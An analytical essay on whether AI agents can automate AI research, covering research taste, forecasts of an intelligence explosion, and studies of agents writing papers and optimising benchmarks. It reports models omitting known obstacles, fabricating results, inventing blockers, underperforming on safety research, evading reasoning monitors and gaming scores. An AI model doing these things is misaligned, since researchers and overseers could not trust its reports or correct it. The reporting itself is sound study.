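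How far the success in security carries over to research depends on the fault. In the easy-first example, an agent can find a missing problem by counting and leaked questions by searching for matching text, so it can confirm these faults almost as easily as a security flaw. There is little reason to expect AI to remain bad at this. The clash between the schedule and the sorted data is harder to diagnose, because someone has to suspect it and then do two training runs. As AI fixes the faults that are easy to confirm, more of the remaining delay will come from faults like this one.

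OpenAI also has some evidence of progress on scientific reasoning. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work done through typed commands. It also set a record on the Vals Science Index, where part of the task is to run experiments and infer how a simulated system works. That is close to the reasoning needed to debug research. However, the designers of a simulated system know how it works and can mark the answer, and the experiments are probably far cheaper than training a language model.

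### What agents leave out of their reports

When an experiment's results don't show whether it ran correctly, the team depends on the agent's account of what happened. An agent that can't fix a fault is still useful if it reports that the data file looked too small or that one of the runs crashed, because someone else can then investigate. If it leaves this out, the team may trust results from a broken experiment.

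OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 got worse in this respect. The safety overview in the company's card, which Mowshowitz quotes, says that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". "Known" means that the models had come across the obstacles and left them out, rather than failing to notice them.

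OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a section called Blocker Deception. A blocker is anything that stops someone from finishing a task, such as a missing file or a broken tool. The test also appeared earlier in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October card for two smaller models, next to a test with a broken search tool. The finding in the overview is a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, so it shows that the problem grew but not how often it occurs. A rise from one report in a thousand to two in a thousand would matter much less than a rise from one in ten to two in ten.

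Other OpenAI models released or tested in 2026 had related problems. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits in the GPT-5.6 card to cases of the model "fabricating research results". According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was not honest with testers about what it had and hadn't done.

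GPT-6 Astra also invented obstacles on safety research tasks. According to OpenAI's account, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the company's researchers noticed Astra abandoning solutions that worked, adding unnecessary preliminary steps and reporting blockers that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning showed no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitoring software didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

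OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on hidden checklists when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half.

The researcher Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the model was strategically underperforming. He thought a simpler explanation was that it treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. Whatever the cause, when the model reports that a task is blocked, a researcher can't tell from the report whether the obstacle is real.

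Some evidence about models' honesty is more encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is only weak evidence of honest reporting, because a model can stay within its permissions and still give a misleading account of an experiment.

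One way to check a model's reports is to read its written reasoning, but this has become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this monitoring in some tests. Because these tests show what a model can do when instructed, they don't establish that it hides faults in everyday research.

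Even a small share of unreported faults can create a lot of extra work. Suppose agents run 1,000 experiments on different ideas, of which 100 would improve a model. A fifth of the runs contain a fault that hides any improvement. The agents notice all these faults but report only three-quarters of them. Of the 100 good ideas, 80 appear as successes, 15 as failures with a warning, and 5 as failures without one. Another 765 experiments, on bad ideas, also appear as failures without a warning, so the team would have to check or repeat 770 experiments to recover the five good ideas.

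## Can AI systems judge which research is worth doing?

A good researcher with 770 apparent failures to recheck would start with the ideas that should have worked, and might recover the five good ones after a few dozen reruns. Knowing which idea to test next is part of research taste. *When Decades Become Days*, an essay about *AI 2027*, says that some staff at the big AI companies have a reputation for research taste, though even they choose experiments with mixed success.

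Taste sounds like something nobody could measure, but parts of it can be tested separately. The trial of easy-first training involves at least four.

| Part of research taste | In the easy-first trial | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Deciding that the order of training problems deserves any chips at all | Have experts compare proposed questions, then see which ones lead somewhere |
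| Predicting which experiment will work | Guessing whether sorted problems will beat shuffled ones | Compare forecasts with results the forecaster hasn't seen |
| Reading the results | Judging whether a one-point lead is real and would survive in a larger model | Compare the conclusions with what later work found |
| Abandoning a dead end | Dropping the idea after two disappointing runs, or redesigning the trial | Follow a long project and see when the researcher changes course |

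*TastyBench*, a project to measure taste in language models, groups designing experiments and interpreting results under "tactical taste". A system could be good at both and still work on a question that doesn't matter.

### What better choices are worth

Suppose a team has enough chips to run 100 trials a month, and 5% of its ideas improve the model. It gets five improvements a month. If it learns to choose better ideas and 10% of them work, it gets ten, as many as it would get by doubling its chips at the old success rate. For this reason, *TastyBench* describes research taste as a multiplier on compute.

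Good choices matter even more when trials are large and few. A team that can run only 20 trials has a 36% chance of finding nothing if 5% of trials succeed, and a 12% chance if 10% do.

They also make positive results more believable. Suppose a trial detects four out of five good ideas, but also shows a false improvement for one bad idea in 20. If 5% of the ideas tested are good, 100 trials find four real improvements and nearly five false ones. If 10% are good, they find eight real ones and four or five false ones. The team with worse taste therefore spends more of its remaining compute following up false improvements.

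This changes the calculation with Amdahl's law, which accounts only for how long each task takes and how much faster it can be done. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that chooses experiments superbly but can't help carry them out, which takes half of the researchers' time. Under Amdahl's law, research can go at most twice as fast. But if the chosen experiments are also worth twice as much, progress can be up to four times as fast. Conversely, if agents run three times as many experiments as people did but each is worth a third as much, the team gains nothing.

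### Where the *AI 2027* numbers come from

*Takeoff Forecast*, part of *AI 2027*, estimates how fast progress would go once AI can do all the coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them. Selection includes having ideas, setting priorities and interpreting results, so it covers most of what people mean by taste. They expected AI to master implementation first. Their forecast gives each later stage a multiplier for how much faster software would improve than if people worked without AI.

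| Stage | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does all the coding as well as the best engineer, but faster and more cheaply | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: also matches the best human researcher in everything else, including taste | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 |

In the first stage, coding goes about 100 times faster, but research goes only five times faster because people still choose the experiments and wait for them to run. The increase from 25 to 250 comes entirely from better research taste.

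To estimate that step, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the survey behind Davidson's sixfold figure (the exact median was 6.25). Eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared a company's best researchers with its median ones. For taste alone, leaving out engineering skill, the median answer was 3.25. The forecast defines a superintelligent researcher as two such jumps above the best person, which multiplies progress by 3.25², or about 10.6, and 25 × 10.6 is roughly 250.

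That is a thin basis for such a large number. Eight people guessed about an imaginary company, and the forecast squares their answer to describe an ability nobody has seen. If they had said 2 instead of 3.25, the same method would give a multiplier of 100.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume that an AI at the limits of intelligence would be at least 1,000 times better than the top people at selecting experiments. They see no sign of diminishing returns among the best human researchers and no reason to think people are near the limit. But a team whose experiments succeed 5% of the time can raise that rate at most 20-fold, to 100%. The remaining factor of 50 would have to come from larger improvements per success. A superintelligent researcher might find those, but we can't infer that from a survey of how much people differ.

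They were less sure how AI would acquire taste. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already have it, and a 30% chance that developing it would need new science instead of more engineering. If the coder lacked taste, they thought people would need about four years to develop it without the coder's help. With that help, the typical time in their simulation fell to about four months.

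The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced this forecast. It defines better research taste as getting more value from each experiment. In the model's three stages, AI first automates coding, then matches the taste of the top human researcher, and then improves itself without people. By the third stage, faster coding hardly helps because compute for experiments is scarce. The model's fastest explosions are mostly what the project calls a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of capability quicker than the last.

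The condition resembles the one for *r*. Suppose the number of experiments per month is fixed, and the value of each grows as *A*^τ when the level of software *A* rises. Putting that in place of labour in Jones's equation, and leaving out the allowance for duplicated effort, gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(τ−β)

Progress accelerates if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, that is, if τ is larger than β. With the β of 0.25 that Davidson and Houlden used, each doubling of software would have to make the average experiment at least 19% more valuable. If each doubling adds only 10%, progress slows, no matter how fast the AI writes code.

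Whether taste improves that quickly is an open question, and the AI Futures Project says many of its model's settings are intuitive guesses. Its simulations range from a takeoff within months to one that stalls and needs more compute. With Eli Lifland's settings, superintelligence arrives within a year of full coding automation in 26% of runs. He raised his own estimate to 30% after considering what the model leaves out.

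METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats research taste and engineering as one skill. This avoids guesswork about taste, but it limits the forecast to when AI will automate research and leaves out how fast progress would go afterwards.

### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

The best-known experiment on AI research ideas had two parts. In 2024, Si and colleagues had experts rate ideas from human researchers and from a language model, without telling them which were which. The AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The experts rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones.

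A research idea can sound novel and still be bad. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out, written either by an expert or by the AI. Reviewers then scored the finished work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed between the idea and the finished project.

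| What reviewers scored | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone tried them, the AI ideas led on expected effectiveness by 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they trailed by 4.13 to 4.78. This shows that they lost their lead and that their quality on paper was misleading. It doesn't show that they were worse, because the final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once.

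The human experts who gave the first scores were misled too. They had to guess whether each proposal would work, and reviewers could spot the weaknesses in the AI ideas only once someone had done the work and there were results to look at. An AI company that had experts pick the best of its model's proposals could make the same mistake and waste compute on weak ideas.

Both parts used language models that are now at least two years old, and the gap may have narrowed since. Even if it has, a newer model's win over humans in a blind comparison of proposals is weak evidence of research taste until someone runs the experiments.

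### Guessing the winner in advance

A model's predictions of research results are easier to grade because the results already exist. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), by Wen and colleagues, a model reads a research goal and two methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and predicts which method scores higher on a set of benchmarks.

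Ordinary versions of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, even with a tool that found relevant papers. Wen and colleagues thought proper training could change this, because people develop such intuition slowly through experience, while a language model can be trained on the results of many papers. They built a specialised system to test this, and also tried it on unpublished projects, whose outcomes couldn't have been in its training data.

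A 2026 successor, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained small models, with 8 billion parameters, to predict which of two competing methods scored higher on a public leaderboard. The dataset is large because leaderboards record thousands of results in a standard form. However, leaderboard methods have usually worked well enough for someone to publish them. Most ideas that a research team considers fail, and a model that has learned to rank good methods may be no better at recognising bad ones.

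Even a perfect choice between two ideas has limited value. Suppose the team with 100 trials a month now thinks of 200 ideas, compares them in pairs, and tests the one that its model prefers from each pair. If 5% of ideas are good and the model picks the good one of a mixed pair with probability *q*, the new hit rate is

0.05² + 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × *q*

Choosing by coin toss (*q* = 0.5) leaves the hit rate at 5%. A model that is right three times out of four raises it to 7.4%, and one that is always right raises it to just under 10%, because most pairs contain no good idea. The gain from 5% to 7.4% is equivalent to running 47 extra trials a month, and the model's forecasts cost almost nothing. To gain much more, the team needs more or better ideas.

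These tests also give the model the question and the candidate answers. A researcher has to think of the two methods, decide which benchmark matters and notice when neither method is worth trying.

### Six days on two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested every part of research taste except choosing the initial question. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. The agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and then the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same problem, reviewed its work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

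One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to detect when models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records, become less accurate because new data differ from the old. This drop can go unnoticed, and the agent had to design a detection method that used distinctive features of how these models work.

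Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of API credit, a separate GPU budget, web access, and six days, including a 24-hour extension. It could delegate work to copies of itself and request reviews of its drafts from a copy that saw only the finished paper and from outside AI reviewing tools. Because agents in trial runs had committed themselves too early, Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a reviewing copy decided that they had explored enough.

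Both papers' authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours, and neither made a fundamental change of direction after that.

The agent on the personality question planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. It got some encouraging results from the first one, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Much later, it gave a rival method the same training budget, and the comparison overturned the agent's main claim. It used the extension for one last nine-hour experiment, which failed.

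The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial changes to the data. It then tried to show that no alarm of the required kind was possible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the result, called this "a huge leap", since six failures don't prove that every other approach would fail. The paper also proposed a more general alarm that beat existing ones on artificial data. On real changes, its score for telling harmful changes from harmless ones fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

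The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the lack of a new contribution and the dense writing. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called its methodological choices "bizarre".

Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing copies never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. One raised Nguyen's objection that negative results from six hand-designed measures did not establish that nothing would work. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers made clear that they had little to report. When one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave that too much weight.

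The AI reviewers noticed the problems, but the agents did not treat the main ones as reasons to start again. The reviews mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar importance. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a related finding that reviews written by language models focus on technical validity and discuss novelty less than expert reviews do. It is also unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

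One agent spent just over a third of its API credit and the other about 40%, although both could check their budgets at any time and had been told to use what was left. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudged how much they could do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers with code to reproduce every result. They overcame every technical obstacle except one known bug in the agent software. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents also reported their negative findings candidly. In five cases, a helper copy of the agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

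A repeat of the alarm question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, ended in much the same way. This agent did find a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out different hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

### How much can two papers show?

Two rejections are weak evidence about an agent's success rate. Before the study, the collaborators' median estimate was that an agent had a 30% chance of getting at least a "weak accept". If that was right, two attempts would both fail 49% of the time. Even with a 75% success rate, both would fail one time in 16.

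The records of how the agents failed are more informative than the count. The same faults appeared in both main runs and in the repeat with another company's model, despite instructions written to prevent them. But the records require interpretation, and the collaborators disagreed over whether the underlying cause was poor judgement, a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early belief.

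The reviewers, who were also co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They released the reviews and the records they could make public so that others can check their judgement. A modest bias wouldn't have changed the verdict, because the scores were only 1 and 2 out of 6.

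A fairer test would also include people working under the same conditions. The original researchers had months and used far more GPU time, and no human researcher attempted either question in six days. The agents had to submit a paper regardless of their results, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative ones. However, they left most of their API credit unspent, and the reviewers complained more about which experiments they chose than about how many they ran.

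The study also tested models that companies have since replaced. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. They planned further tests with newer models and more papers. Until those results appear, the study is good evidence of a weakness in mid-2026 but much weaker evidence about systems released at the end of the year.

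### When a number says what is better

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better at a different kind of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked it to reduce ten known faults of language models, including flattering the user, stating falsehoods under pressure and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score, and shared the result so the other four could build on it.

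The score came from three to five benchmarks for each fault. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closes 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks scores zero, while one that closes 50% on each scores 50%, although both have an ordinary average of 50%. The agents therefore had to look for methods that worked in general. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

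The agents reduced all ten faults. The leading methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

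Chen and colleagues say the contest was uneven. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, so they couldn't improve it. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good, random error would raise the highest score above their true quality by more than 2.5 times the typical error of one measurement. On three of the seven faults, every human idea either scored zero or failed the check for damage, so the agents had little to beat. A researcher who could see that a method had failed on one benchmark would probably have fixed it.

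A second comparison avoids most of these problems. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. Both groups did about equally well, which suggests that agents with a score to guide them did not noticeably benefit from an experienced researcher's choice of direction.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports a similar result on another problem with a clear measure of success. AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they outperformed human researchers.

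### What the score replaces

Since Opus 4.8 did the work in both studies, the difference must come from the tasks and the conditions.

| | Unpublished papers | Alignment failures |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A paper good enough for a leading conference | A higher score on several benchmarks |
| Who chose the measure of success | Mostly the agent | The researchers |
| Feedback | Written reviews | A number after each trial |
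| Typical trial | From a quick test to many hours | About 30 minutes of training |
| Final attempts judged | One paper per question | About 150 methods per fault |

A clear score removes much of the need for research taste. People had already chosen the question when they picked the ten faults and the benchmarks. The agents didn't need to predict which method would work, because they could test one in half an hour and judge the result by comparing two numbers. They could recognize a dead end when the score stopped rising, and they could check the shared leaderboard to see whether another agent had found something better.

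The agents working on the papers had to supply all of this themselves. The alarm question could have had a score too, by counting how often an alarm is right. But the agent had to choose the data for that count, and it chose artificial changes that gave little evidence about real ones.

The score probably isn't the whole explanation, because the two studies also used different standards. Reviewers marked the papers down for lack of originality, while a training method only had to work. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one known technique, in which the model learns from its own better answers, so a conference reviewer might have rejected those too. Separating the effects of the score and the standard would require giving agents the same question with and without a fixed measure of success.

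Agents can also exploit how they are scored. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two-thirds of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. When agents worked on a single benchmark instead of several, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. Building a good set of benchmarks therefore takes judgement, which people supplied in this study.

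Where such measures exist, weak taste may not hold AI back much. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. A model helping to train a stronger one is close to what the feedback loop requires, though the trial covered only ten kinds of behaviour and people had designed the audit.

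*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on questions without a reliable measure can look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect. Chen and colleagues add that some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each trial would take far longer than half an hour and the agents could try fewer ideas.

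How much this matters for an intelligence explosion depends on how much of AI research has a usable score. Making training code faster clearly has one, but deciding which new kind of training to try at full scale mostly doesn't. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. Agents like Opus 4.8 can already contribute if most progress comes from improving scores on known measures. If progress instead depends on a few good decisions about what to try next, people will have to make those decisions until AI judgement improves.

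## Can more agents or more training make up for these weaknesses?

If an AI company's agents are bad at choosing which research to pursue, the company could let them try far more ideas than people could, or train them to choose better.

Trying many ideas can produce a success even if nobody knows beforehand which idea will work. If each idea has a 2% chance of working, 100 independent tries have an 87% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.98^100), and 200 have a 98% chance.

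Somebody does need to recognise it afterwards. Suppose a checker passes every good idea but also wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones. Out of 100 ideas, it passes the 2 good ones and about 5 of the 98 bad ones, so only 29% of what it passes is good. Trying ten times as many ideas yields ten times as many of both. If a share *p* of ideas is good and the checker wrongly passes a share *f* of the bad ones, the good share of what it passes is

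*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

| Bad ideas wrongly passed | Good share if 2% of ideas are good | Good share if 10% are good |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 36% |
| 5% | 29% | 69% |
| 1% | 67% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 99% |

More accurate checking can make up for poor taste. Agents with poor taste and a 1% error rate in checking do about as well as agents whose ideas are five times as likely to be good but whose checks have a 5% error rate. Adding a second check with the same 5% error rate would raise the share of passing ideas that are good from 29% to 89%, if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. The second check doesn't help if both rely on the same leaked test questions.

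Checking ideas also has to be cheap. If a trial takes an hour on one chip, 100 trials cost little. If each trial needs a million-dollar training run, 100 trials cost $100 million, and a team that can tell which ten are worth running saves $90 million. The ideas also have to differ, because if 100 agents come up with only ten distinct ideas between them, their chance of a success falls from 87% to 18%.

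### Where checking is cheap

Speeding up training code meets these conditions, because a computer can time every attempt. On Anthropic's own test of this skill, its models made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The figure describes one test program, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times as fast. The agents that reduced known faults of language models also received a score after each half-hour trial.

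Human researchers also benefit when agents make ideas easier to test. Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast quotes an Anthropic researcher from METR's study of the company, who said some promising directions came about because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If each idea has a 2% chance of being good, ten ideas have an 18% chance of including at least one good one. People still think of the ideas and judge the results, but the agents do the testing.

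AI has made its most dramatic progress of this kind in mathematics. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 they began to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried or that had a similar solution in the literature. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem.

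Even in mathematics, AI can produce results faster than people can check them. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind that result. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors. A person still has to confirm that the Lean version states the original problem correctly, but that is much quicker than reading a long argument line by line. An expert has to read the other manuscripts, so a thousand more of them would mainly add to the number waiting to be checked.

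### What agents have added to the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun tests how much a large volume of work helps in AI research. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. In April, METR (2026) published an analysis of the 77 records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. Together, the records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speed-up. A METR researcher used Claude Code to help grade each record by how original its idea was.

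Ideas rated shallow or moderate, from installing a newer library to adapting a known method, produced a 21-fold speed-up. Deep ideas and breakthroughs multiplied that by only about 1.5. This favors relying on volume, since agents can work through modest ideas quickly. But the contest's score measures only part of a deep idea's value. The third record introduced Muon, a new method of adjusting a model during training, which developers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 later adopted.

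Contestants may also be running out of ideas to borrow. Only one of the first 20 records used an idea that contestants invented themselves, compared with a third of the later ones.

Four of the records credit an AI agent, and METR rated none of their ideas as deep. It cautions that this is weak evidence of a difference between agents and people, because recent human records look much the same. Each agent also shares the credit with a person, and METR couldn't tell how much direction that person gave or how many attempts had failed. One agent, Station, discovered that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a fault that human contestants had missed for months. So agents can sometimes find the silent faults that make research hard to debug, at least in a small program with a fast test.

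In July, METR (2026) examined how much an agent could achieve in this contest with more money alone. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, which METR valued at roughly $2,500. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, so people in the contest also rely on repeated attempts.

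METR then started six agent runs from a record set in March. After more than $10,000 of spending, their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, enough for people to achieve a speed-up of just over 1%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured the final programs again, because the agents had mistaken training runs that were faster by chance for improvements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, though METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

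These runs tested agents working alone, and METR notes that agents could still help people a great deal. The agents had constant access to 32 chips and ran many experiments, which made up most of the cost. METR expects better software to make the same gains cheaper but doubts it would raise the maximum gain.

An agent that beats people with its first $1,000 doesn't get the same gain from a second $1,000. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. If agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, they soon run out of them, as a picker runs out of apples within reach. Suppose an agent has a 4% chance per try on half of all problems and no chance on the other half. Its average chance per try is 2%, but with 100 tries it solves only 49% of the problems, and no number of tries takes it past 50%.

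With much more compute, agents have set records on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 hours of chip time. The best result came from Opus, which reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

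Prime Intellect's comparison of many models suggests that a better model helps more than a longer search. The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 3,010 within a day, slightly better than Opus 4.8 managed in three days. After almost nine days it reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record. These figures are the company's own and show each model's best result. The models may also have learned some of the contestants' published methods during training.

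### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel accepts that AI has progressed mostly on mathematical problems with checkable answers. He quotes Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. But he thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Most proofs matter to mathematicians because of the understanding they bring, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains a better model. Working through thousands of minor conjectures would do little for mathematics, but Patel thinks the equivalent in AI research would be enormously valuable.

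Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, uses the transformer as his main example. Google researchers published this design in 2017, and nearly all current language models are based on it. Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier. Many already knew about attention, its central component, which lets a model connect words that are far apart. An agent that kept combining known ideas might therefore have found the transformer without exceptional research taste.

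METR's analysis of the speedrun cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the biggest efficiency gains come from inventions, including the transformer, whose benefits grow with scale. A trial with a small model may show little of that benefit. Agents that keep only the ideas that do best in small trials could therefore discard the best ones, and running more small trials wouldn't recover them.

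Astronomy offers a similar case. Copernicus was right to put the Sun at the centre, but he assumed circular orbits, and his model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's. An automatic score for accuracy would therefore have favoured Ptolemy's model. Patel tells this story in *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, and concludes that verifying a correct idea can take decades or longer.

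Patel's critics also object that someone has to invent the score. Cindy Wu argued that most of the work of building advanced AI is turning vague aims into measures that a model can't cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist. In pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers can measure how well it predicts text it has never seen. They can also test how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model that knows only texts written before 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that a method developed for one score often helps with others. For instance, the transformer's inventors were trying to improve translation.

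The reply works well for pre-training, where the score closely matches the aim, but less well for the other tests. For the relativity test, developers would have to train a separate model for each idea they wanted to compare, which rules out thousands of tries. METR also points out that the effect of a new pre-training method on the largest models may become clear only after millions of dollars of training. METR's *Notes* recorded that even coding tests, among the best-developed scores in the field, pass a lot of work that project maintainers would reject.

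Patel is probably right about the large part of AI research that consists of tuning known methods against a reliable score. But his argument doesn't cover ideas that look bad until someone tests them at full scale, and those may include the most valuable ones.

### Ten thousand agents

Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding more agents wouldn't make up for weak research judgement. He thinks more agents mostly get through many problems sooner, and do much less to bring harder problems within reach. On the other hand, about 10,000 agents worked at the same time on the Navier–Stokes problem, and if a swarm of that size can solve a Millennium Prize problem, a larger one might also make up for weak judgement.

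Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 support him. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, going from one agent to ten improved results the most, and adding more helped much less. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

OpenAI's Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems, also gives the use of many agents little credit for the mathematics. He said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" work, because OpenAI had trained a very powerful model. He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000, but OpenAI hadn't tested this because running so many is expensive.

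The feedback loop depends heavily on how much extra agents speed up research. In Jones's equation, research speed grows as *L*^λ, where *L* is the number of researchers. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to human teams. At those values, using 100 times as many agents would make research 10 to 25 times as fast. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on hard problems points to logarithmic returns or worse, where each doubling of the swarm adds at most a fixed amount.

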